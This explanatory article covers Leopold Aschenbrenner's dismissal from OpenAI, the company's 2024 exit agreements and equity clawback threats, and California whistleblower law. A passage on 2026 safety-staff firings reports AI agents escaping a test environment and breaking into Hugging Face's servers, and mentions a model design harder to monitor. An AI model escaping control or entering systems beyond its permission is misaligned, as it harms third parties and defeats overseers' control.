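# Leopold Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement

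## What OpenAI's exit documents said

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. After leaving, he published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI and, as Goldman (2025) recounts, turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had fired him that spring and had offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars". He turned down the equity because he did not want to sign the exit agreement that came with it.

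OpenAI's exit agreements were already notorious by the time of the interview. They combined a release of legal claims with a promise of secrecy and a promise not to criticise the company. In the weeks before the interview, leaked copies had shown that OpenAI threatened the equity staff had already earned if they refused to sign.

### Vesting, the cliff and the clauses

Technology start-ups pay their staff partly in equity. At OpenAI, according to the news site Vox, equity often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Equity grants vest, which means that employees earn them in portions by staying at the company. Often nothing vests until a set date, called the cliff, when the first portion vests all at once.

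Suppose an engineer joins a company with a grant of 480 units that vests over four years. The first 120 vest at twelve months, known as the cliff, and ten more vest each month after that. If she leaves after eleven months, she owns none of them. If she leaves after thirteen, she owns 130, and the other 350 lapse, which is normal. It is not normal for the company to take back or cancel the 130 she owns, which is called a clawback. Staff think of vested equity as pay they have already received, so a clawback looks to them much like a demand to return last year's salary.

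OpenAI's equity at the time took the form of profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of the holding companies behind the units, warns on its title page that the mission comes before any duty to make money and that the company may never turn a profit. A holder who wants cash therefore depends on a tender offer, an event the company arranges for holders to sell some of their equity.

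The exit papers also contained a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a promise to keep specified information secret, and a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. Only the second would stop a former employee from calling a public product launch reckless. NDAs are routine in the technology industry, as IT Brew (2024) noted, but the threat to vested equity was unusual. The legality of non-disparagement clauses was less certain, because in 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, had severely restricted them in severance agreements, though its decision did not cover supervisors.

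### The letter and the release

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) broke the story on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen an exit agreement that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had said publicly that he refused to sign. On 22 May, Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and reproduced the most important ones.

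OpenAI made the threat through two documents. In the first, a letter confirming an employee's resignation, OpenAI (2024) told the employee that units would stop vesting on the last day of work, and that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The company cited section 4 of the unit grant agreement, the contract under which the employee had received the equity, as its authority.

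The second document, headed "General Release", contains a broad promise not to sue. The employee gives up claims for wrongful termination, retaliation, whistleblowing and much else, except those that cannot legally be waived. Clause 10 goes well beyond an ordinary release of claims by requiring the employee to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and is liable if any of them reveals the terms.

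Clause 14 contains the non-disparagement promise. The employee agrees to make no disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. It does have exceptions for court orders, legal obligations and labour-law rights that an employee cannot sign away, and a defence lawyer could argue that a statement was not reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A cautious person would read the clause as a "lifelong ban on criticism", though that description is perhaps a little broader than the wording.

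Under clause 11, if OpenAI establishes a breach, it can recover damages, legal fees and any equity that the employee received under the agreement. An employee could therefore lose their units not only by refusing to sign but also by speaking years after signing.

In contract law, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something for it, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI's only promise in return, in clause 1, is that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", which is equity the employee had already earned. The company could reply that the grant had carried this condition from the start, which is presumably why the letter cites it. A former employee could reply that agreeing to sign a "release of claims" some day is not agreeing to permanent silence. It is unclear which argument a court would have preferred. Chambord Benton-Hayes,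 a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The letter gave staff 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, a representative answered that the agreement had to be signed within the seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

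Most people gave in. When one person refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units. It wrote instead that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which would leave him with equity he had no way of selling.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, the day after the first article. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote on X. He said the company had never clawed any back and the provision about cancelling equity should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

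Four days later the leaked documents showed whose names were on the paperwork.

| Document | What it provides | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter, 2024 | Staff must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon |
| General Release, 2024 | Secrecy and non-disparagement in return for keeping vested units | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
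| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Vested units vanish without a release within 60 days; OpenAI controls who may sell | Sam Altman |

Besides the 60-day rule, the 2023 documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and the same discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. The signature page that Vox described had three signatures, all Altman's.

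Altman's signature does not prove that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign long contracts that lawyers have drafted. By "this" he may have meant the way his staff were treating people who left, not the wording of a year-old agreement. But the clauses gave several separate powers over the pay of everyone at the company, and OpenAI has not explained how they were included without his knowledge. When Vox asked about that, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question. Kwon's own position is harder to defend than Altman's, because he signed a short letter that contains the 60-day demand in plain language.

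OpenAI also said in its defence that it had never carried out the threat. After the first article appeared, a spokesperson told Piper, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity," and said the company would not do so in future to people who declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI thought this was a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson said only, "This statement reflects reality."

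Nothing in the published documents contradicts OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because most people signed, and a company has no need to cancel the equity of those who do. The claim would also remain true if OpenAI shut someone out of every tender offer, since that person's units would still exist on paper. OpenAI told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it expected no change. That addresses the concern about people who join competitors, but not whether someone who had refused to sign could sell at all.

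### The releases of May 2024

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI then announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. In a 23 May message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it assured former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed.

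OpenAI did not send everyone the same wording about the non-disparagement promise. Former employees quoted two versions in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "is releasing you" from any non-disparagement provision. In the other, it wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which leaves OpenAI the right to enforce the promise and describes only its present plans. New managers or a sufficiently damaging critic might lead it to revise those plans.

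Even the stronger version of the email may not have changed the agreement legally. Clause 19 of the General Release allows changes only in "a writing signed by the Parties", and an email from one side does not clearly qualify. A former employee's lawyer could answer that OpenAI was waiving its own right, not changing the contract, and clause 19 does not require waivers to be signed. OpenAI would also look bad in any such dispute, because it had told the press it was releasing former employees. For most people the practical risk was probably small after 23 May, whichever email they got.

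OpenAI stated one exception, releasing people "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. In the leaked General Release only the employee makes that promise, so anyone with a mutual clause must have signed something else, probably individually negotiated terms. OpenAI did not name these people or say how many there were. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI's statement also made no commitment on tender offers, which Piper had called for in Vox.

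### The paper Aschenbrenner did not sign

All of these documents belonged to people other than Aschenbrenner. No one appears to have published the agreement that OpenAI offered him, and there are two reasons to think it differed from the leaked form.

The leaked letter confirms a "voluntary resignation", whereas Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI fired him, and he and the company disagree about why. More importantly, the General Release lets an employee keep only vested units. Under clause 2, unvested equity expires unless the company and the employee have agreed otherwise in writing. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was "right before my cliff", meaning that none of his equity had vested, so he would have received no equity if he had signed the standard form without such an agreement.

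If his account is accurate, OpenAI offered him something extra in a document the public has not seen. The leaked documents do not show whether it had the same lifelong non-disparagement clause, bound him to the same secrecy, or included any promise from OpenAI in return. They are still the best available guide to its likely terms, because they show what OpenAI asked of other people who left that year. In one of the emails that Vox published, a company representative held a departing employee to the seven-day deadline that same spring.

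## Aschenbrenner's account of his firing and OpenAI's denial

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the technology news site The Information reported that the reason was a leak. His account in the interview with Patel is by far the fullest of the dismissal, but nearly all of it has no source but him, because OpenAI has responded to only parts of it.

### The memo and the warning

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient". He thought foreign actors could steal the company's key algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he calls a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

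Aschenbrenner says that within days of sharing the memo with the board, he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about it. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it. By his account, the HR representative also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

The reason for the warning is unclear from this account. Aschenbrenner says it was for going to the board, but the remark about racism is a complaint about what he wrote. Patel, who introduced him as a friend, suggested in the company's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. Patel then countered his own point by saying that the board was supposed to make sure OpenAI kept to its mission and needed this kind of information to do so.

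### The lawyer's questions and the shared document

In spring 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside to talk, and he says the conversation quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can, including how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him.

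The investigators talked to a couple of Aschenbrenner's colleagues, then fired him. He says they had gone through all his digital records from his time at OpenAI, "and that's when they found the leak."

If the investigators found the leak only after asking about loyalty, something else had started the inquiry. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the loyalty questions as a sign that OpenAI saw raising any concern as a threat. But Aschenbrenner does not say what started the inquiry, and OpenAI may have been looking for the source of some other leak. He is also a little vague about the order of events. He says that during the investigation he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, so someone had probably asked him about it before the dismissal.

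The document contained ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner spent a day on it, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster but left in a link to some internal slides, which did not work for outsiders. He shared the document as an ordinary Google Doc from his OpenAI email account.

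Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to say which part was confidential. The company singled out a line that gave 2027-2028 as the date to plan for and also mentioned "not setting timelines for preparedness". He replies that the superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon in 2023, which runs to 2027, and that Altman said such things in public all the time. This is a good answer about the date, but it doesn't address the second half of the line, which sounds like a comment on how OpenAI was preparing, or failing to prepare. A company could reasonably want to keep that private, but that might not justify firing someone over it.

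He also says that staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. That may well be true, but it would settle little, because a company can have a strict written policy, usually let staff ignore it, and choose when to enforce it. OpenAI has not said publicly which rule he broke.

Morris (2024), citing The Information, wrote in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked information to journalists. This is a more serious leak than Patel or the New York Times described. Patel cited the same outlet but mentioned only leaking, and the Times later wrote only that he had leaked information outside the company. The mention of journalists is probably a mistake.

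### The smaller charges and the staff letter

OpenAI added two lesser allegations. It said he had been unforthcoming because he had not remembered who received the document, and it objected to how he discussed policy with outsiders. He had told a couple of external researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. The company also cited a direct message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier.

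Aschenbrenner himself brings up the letter that staff circulated during the November crisis. He was one of the few people who declined to sign it, "despite pressure to do so". He thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board.

Aschenbrenner admits that he "ruffled some feathers", was "probably annoying at times" about security and could have been more politically savvy. He had also pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments and questioned whether OpenAI should build the infrastructure for AGI with authoritarian governments. He says the company had no obligation to keep him and could reasonably have told him that it no longer trusted him to "toe the company line". But OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him. If the promotion came after the HR warning, which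 his dates allow, the company cannot have thought the warning very serious at the time.

Aschenbrenner's account combines what people at OpenAI told him with what he inferred. He says he was told what HR objected to, which line was confidential, what the smaller charges were and why his punishment was dismissal. He infers that the board had pressed the leadership about security, and marks this with "apparently". He reports the questions about loyalty but does not say that anyone gave disloyalty as a reason for firing him, or that anyone mentioned the letter at the dismissal.

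### Whether OpenAI's denial contradicts him

Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, and Aschenbrenner answered that it meant the warning he had received over it. By his account, he was disciplined for the shared document and was fired because he had already been warned over the memo.

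Aschenbrenner is not entirely consistent about the memo's role in his firing. At one point in the interview with Patel, he makes the stronger claim that it was "a major reason". A year later, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) summarised him as arguing that the memo was the real reason, which is slightly further than he went with Patel.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied in the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised there, but that "this did not lead to his separation."

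The two statements can both be true. Suppose a driver with nine penalty points for speeding gets three more for using her phone, which brings her to the limit. It is natural to say she lost her licence for using her phone, but she would have kept it without the speeding points. Similarly, Bourgeois may have been talking about the final incident that led to the firing, and Aschenbrenner about everything that contributed to it.

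OpenAI could also distinguish between Aschenbrenner's concerns and the way he raised them. Bourgeois said the concerns did not lead to Aschenbrenner's departure, and the company could maintain that HR had warned him only for going to the board. The alleged remark about racism would make that defence harder to maintain, because it was about the concerns themselves.

If Bourgeois meant that the memo played no part at all, though, either she or Aschenbrenner is wrong. Morris read the denial that way, writing that the company had told the Times the dismissal was not connected with the memo. Bourgeois's own words are less definite, and she did not deny that HR had warned him or that someone had cited the warning at the dismissal. Companies seldom discuss personnel files in the press, so her silence on these points is not an admission. But Aschenbrenner's narrower claim is probably true, because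 it is specific, OpenAI has not contradicted it, and it gives him a smaller grievance than he could have claimed.

Bourgeois also said that OpenAI disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work". Goldman took this to cover the circumstances of Aschenbrenner's departure. In the Times, Bourgeois said it included his description of OpenAI's security, and one incident in particular.

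### Which security incident he meant

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), has the fullest version of the Times story. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its AI. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they took the hacker to be a private person and knew of no link to another country's government.

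According to the Times, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and it was the one he had alluded to on the podcast. Bourgeois agreed that it was the same breach, but countered that it was an incident "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". A shorter version of the story, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omits both her remark and the briefing of the board.

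The dates do not fit Aschenbrenner's account. He says he wrote the memo while working at OpenAI and that the incident occurred a few weeks later. If OpenAI had dealt with the hack before he arrived, it cannot be the incident he meant. If his equity had the usual twelve-month vesting cliff and he had not reached it in April 2024, he must have joined after April 2023, which supports Bourgeois on when he arrived.

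Patel's transcript also has a footnote at Aschenbrenner's mention of the incident, correcting an earlier link that "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote does not identify the linked page or the incident he meant. There is no evidence that the link led to coverage of the 2023 hack.

Most likely there were two incidents and the Times picked the wrong one. In that case Bourgeois was rebutting something Aschenbrenner had not said, and OpenAI had a second serious security failure, probably later in 2023, that it has not described. Aschenbrenner could instead have heard about the hack after joining and later confused the order of events, but the board already knew about the hack, so it would have been an odd reason to write to them. His decision to go over his managers' heads would be easier to excuse if the breach was new.

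### What colleagues told Fortune

For the 2025 profile in Fortune, Goldman interviewed more than a dozen people, including Aschenbrenner's friends, acquaintances and former colleagues, many of whom spoke anonymously. Aschenbrenner declined to comment. The strongest support for him came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI and spoke under his own name. Aaronson had proposed watermarking ChatGPT's output so that people could recognise text written by AI, but the proposal had stalled. Aschenbrenner immediately took responsibility for pushing it.

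Others found him arrogant and politically clumsy. One current OpenAI researcher was alarmed by how readily he would be "astringent at meetings" or annoy his superiors. A former employee called him "a bit abrasive". These accounts fit what he concedes about himself, and they make it easier to believe that managers wanted him gone for reasons other than one old document. They don't show whether managers objected to his manner or to what he was saying, which are hard to separate in someone who keeps complaining about security.

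The most damaging allegation is that Aschenbrenner casually told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) OpenAI had. Several researchers told Goldman that this happened at a holiday party, and two people said they had overheard the remark. Both men denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false".

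Two anonymous people say they heard the exchange, which makes the claim hard to dismiss, but both men alleged to have taken part deny it. If it happened, Aschenbrenner was careless with the same kind of information he says he removed from his document before sharing it. Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing, so it is relevant only to Aschenbrenner's general discretion.

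Some former colleagues also wondered whether he had been preparing his essay series and hedge fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched both within two months of leaving. Goldman presents this as speculation. His views were known inside the company because he had previewed the essays' themes in a talk at an all-hands meeting.

### The firings of autumn 2026

OpenAI fired three more members of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026, again over the handling of information. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Of the three people fired, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program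 manager on the safety team.

After the Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers.

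The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted a short explanation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

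*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives some of the detail. Jasmine Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it to the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models could still be monitored. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor.

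OpenAI answered the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but it has not said publicly what any of the three did.

Parts of this closely resemble Aschenbrenner's case. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all say their contact with outsiders was normal at the time, and Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed the sensitive parts first. In both cases OpenAI denied that safety concerns were the reason. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about "a shared board-level memo", which they say the company never raised with them.

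The cases also differ in important ways. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI identified a document and, when pressed, a line in it, whereas Korbak describes only a general complaint. Aschenbrenner chose to send his document out for comments, but OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR, and according to the letter, the company was still writing internal policies during the investigation. The charge against Jasmine Wang, as she reports it, does not involve outsiders. Aschenbrenner had also already received a warning, and none of the other three mentions receiving one.

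The later firings are therefore weak evidence about the earlier one. They fit the suspicion that OpenAI uses its rules on sharing information against inconvenient staff. But safety researchers probably talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so even a company that applied its rules evenly would catch more of them. It would help to know how OpenAI responds when someone on a product team shares a planning document with three friends in the field.

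## The equity he turned down

Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's offer comes from about a minute of the podcast. Patel mentioned reports that former employees had to sign an NDA to get their vested equity, and asked whether Aschenbrenner had signed one.

Aschenbrenner said he had not signed the agreement. "My situation was a little different because I was right before my cliff," he explained. OpenAI "still offered" him the equity, but he didn't want to sign. "Freedom is priceless," he said. He told Patel the equity was worth close to a million dollars.

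Patel then suggested that someone at OpenAI must have known the company was offering equity in return for silence on the subjects they were discussing. Aschenbrenner didn't take this up. He said he didn't know the whole situation, that making vested equity depend on an NDA was "pretty rough", and that "it might be different if it's a severance agreement". Patel tried once more, saying that an employee who had signed presumably couldn't give such an interview. "Quite possibly not," Aschenbrenner replied. "I don't know."

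Aschenbrenner had not reached the cliff, so he had no vested equity for OpenAI to take away. People who retell the story often say that he gave up vested equity, which is an easy mistake because Patel had asked about vested equity and the leaked documents were in the news. His position was like that of the engineer who leaves after eleven months, if her company offered her the first 120 units anyway in return for a signature. He never said that OpenAI had threatened him, and his remark about severance agreements describes his own case fairly well.

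### Paying for silence

The difference matters most in contract law. Under section 1605 of California's Civil Code, a benefit counts as consideration only if the person who gets it is "not lawfully entitled" to it already. The leaked form arguably fails that test. A company that offers an employee units to which she has no claim is giving something up, so a court could much more easily enforce the promise she makes in return. Signing would therefore probably have bound Aschenbrenner more tightly than the leaked form bound most of the people who signed it.

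The distinction also matters ethically, because someone who turns down extra money ends up no poorer than if the company had never offered it, while someone who refuses under threat of a clawback may lose most of their savings. Mowshowitz granted that Aschenbrenner's case was "how it is supposed to work", since OpenAI had offered him real consideration, but still thought it was terrible public policy.

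The policy problem is that silence has the same effect on everyone else whether the company paid for it or extorted it. On the day the podcast came out, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies not to make any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, which would rule out both paying for silence about those risks and coercing it. OpenAI could answer that paying for a quiet exit is ordinary business, and that anyone who dislikes the price can decline, as Aschenbrenner did. That is a good answer for most companies, but a weaker one for a company that warns of catastrophic risks from its own technology, because its staff are among the few people who can check how it handles them.

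The distinction between earned and unearned equity is also less sharp than the law makes it. Aschenbrenner probably used "the equity" to mean the portion due to vest at the cliff. If so, he had already done most of the work for it, and a colleague who had started a few weeks earlier might have owned the same amount outright.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

People confuse Daniel Kokotajlo's case with Aschenbrenner's. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

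Kokotajlo found the units hard to value but estimated that they made up at least about 85% of his family's net worth. In the end he kept them, because OpenAI abandoned the threat after Piper's first article.

| | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| How he left | Resigned in April 2024 | OpenAI fired him in April 2024 |
| His equity at the time | Vested | Just short of vesting |
| What he would get for signing | Units he already owned | Units he had no claim to |
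| What he expected refusal to cost | At least about 85% of his family's net worth | Close to a million dollars |
| What happened to the equity | He kept it | OpenAI's promises of May 2024 covered only vested units |

Kokotajlo took the bigger risk relative to what he had, and the equity at stake was already his. But Aschenbrenner seems to have given up more in the end. The public outcry over clawbacks gave OpenAI a reason to let Kokotajlo keep the equity it had threatened to take, but not to give Aschenbrenner equity he had never owned.

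Neither man became free to say whatever he liked. Kokotajlo has pointed out that he is still bound by the confidentiality obligations he accepted when he joined, and that he only avoided new ones. The same is presumably true of Aschenbrenner. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he still couldn't reveal its secrets. If his papers resembled the General Release, he also kept the right to talk about the offer and to sue over his dismissal.

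### Whether OpenAI timed the dismissal

A company that wants a signature could gain leverage by firing an employee shortly before the vesting cliff. It could then offer the nearly earned equity, which it no longer owed, in exchange for signing, and the contract would have proper consideration. Mowshowitz wrote that the timing "does not seem like a coincidence" and that one might presume OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner early to get this leverage.

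The only evidence for that motive is the timing. Aschenbrenner doesn't allege it, and no document or colleague has supported it. Vesting cliffs exist partly so that companies can let new staff go in the first year without giving them equity, which gives managers a reason to settle doubts about someone before that date. Firing someone for that reason might be unkind, but the aim would be to save equity rather than to buy silence.

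A stronger reason for doubt is that in April 2024 OpenAI still thought its exit papers gave it plenty of leverage over people whose equity had vested. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in the agreements people signed on joining, the company had also threatened to take their vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included breaches of confidentiality. OpenAI has since withdrawn that clause, but at the time it could have waited until after the cliff, fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, and threatened to cancel his units without offering him anything.

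A lawyer who doubted that the clawback would survive in court might still have preferred the early firing because it made for a sounder contract. This is possible but rather elaborate, since OpenAI would have had to notice in April a legal weakness that its standard exit papers did not address. Probably the timing made the offer possible but was not why OpenAI fired him.

### What a million dollars of OpenAI equity was worth

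Aschenbrenner's figure was for PPUs, not cash, and he didn't explain how he or OpenAI had arrived at it. The natural price would have been that of the last tender offer before his dismissal, which valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). That sale had finished in February, so he would have had to wait for another one to sell his PPUs.

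He might have waited a long time to sell the equity. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, described a sale of equity to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December, at a valuation of $157 billion. Only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could sell. Aschenbrenner had joined in 2023, so he would not have qualified even if OpenAI had counted from his original grant.

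OpenAI also favoured people who still worked there. In at least two earlier tender offers, CNBC reported, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that both groups would take part equally. The SoftBank sale had a $10 million limit for everyone, but if there were too many sellers, current staff came first and former staff could count on selling only $2 million. Aschenbrenner's equity was worth less than $1 million, so these limits would have affected him only if its value had risen above $2 million.

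The company's power to buy the units back was more of a threat. A document quoted by CNBC allowed OpenAI to redeem a former employee's interest at any time, "in its sole and absolute discretion", for its fair market value. This alarmed former employees because they had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities each time they received units. A zero value on the day of the grant is normal for a claim on future profits and doesn't make the units worthless later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell units back for nothing. Still, holders needed the company's permission to sell and depended on it for the price if it chose to buy.

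Ravi Parikh, whose comment Mowshowitz quoted, concluded that a million dollars of OpenAI equity had a far lower expected value than the same amount of equity in Anthropic or several other companies. His judgement was sensible in June 2024 but proved too pessimistic about OpenAI. In 2026 the company bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

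If Aschenbrenner's million was based on the February 2024 price and his units had risen with the valuation, they would have been worth about $1.8 million in the SoftBank sale and nearly $10 million in 2026. The true figures would be lower because the new shares a company issues to raise money dilute the existing ones. He would also have had to stay quiet, because a critical interview could have cost him all his equity if his papers had the same penalty for a breach as the General Release.

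### What California law allowed

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and by 2024 California already limited what employers could put in severance agreements. Section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code forbids terms that stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about working conditions must state this exception in wording close to the statute's. The employer must also tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so.

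OpenAI's termination papers expired after seven days, possibly because seven calendar days normally include five business days. That may also be why its representative could describe the company as doing things by the book.

The statute would not have helped Aschenbrenner much, because it protects talk about illegal conduct and most of what he wanted to discuss was legal. In 2024 no statute plainly required an AI company to protect its model weights from foreign spies, keep a promise about computing power or avoid building data centres with authoritarian governments. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has the same gap, because it covers reports of violations of the law. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, said of the whole field that an employee has a right to report a crime, but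 that being unsafe is often not a crime.

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the largest AI models. It forbids their developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, and forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight or escaping control.

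The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. As a superalignment researcher, Aschenbrenner would have a good claim to be covered, but OpenAI could object that he studied how to control future systems and that security was another team's job.

Whether the security memo would qualify depends on what it contained. Stolen model weights could lead to a catastrophe, but a general warning about espionage might not amount to a specific and substantial danger. He would have a stronger case under the transparency rules, which require large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. A memo showing that OpenAI had broken its published commitments on weights would probably count, but one about stolen algorithms might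 not.

SB 53 would help more with his decision to go to the board. It protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, which plausibly includes directors. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and share them with their officers and directors every quarter. If Aschenbrenner's memo qualified, the company could not lawfully have given him a warning for sharing it with the board.

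His account of the firing would then become important evidence. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, not that it was the main reason. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. That would be difficult for a company that had told him the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning."

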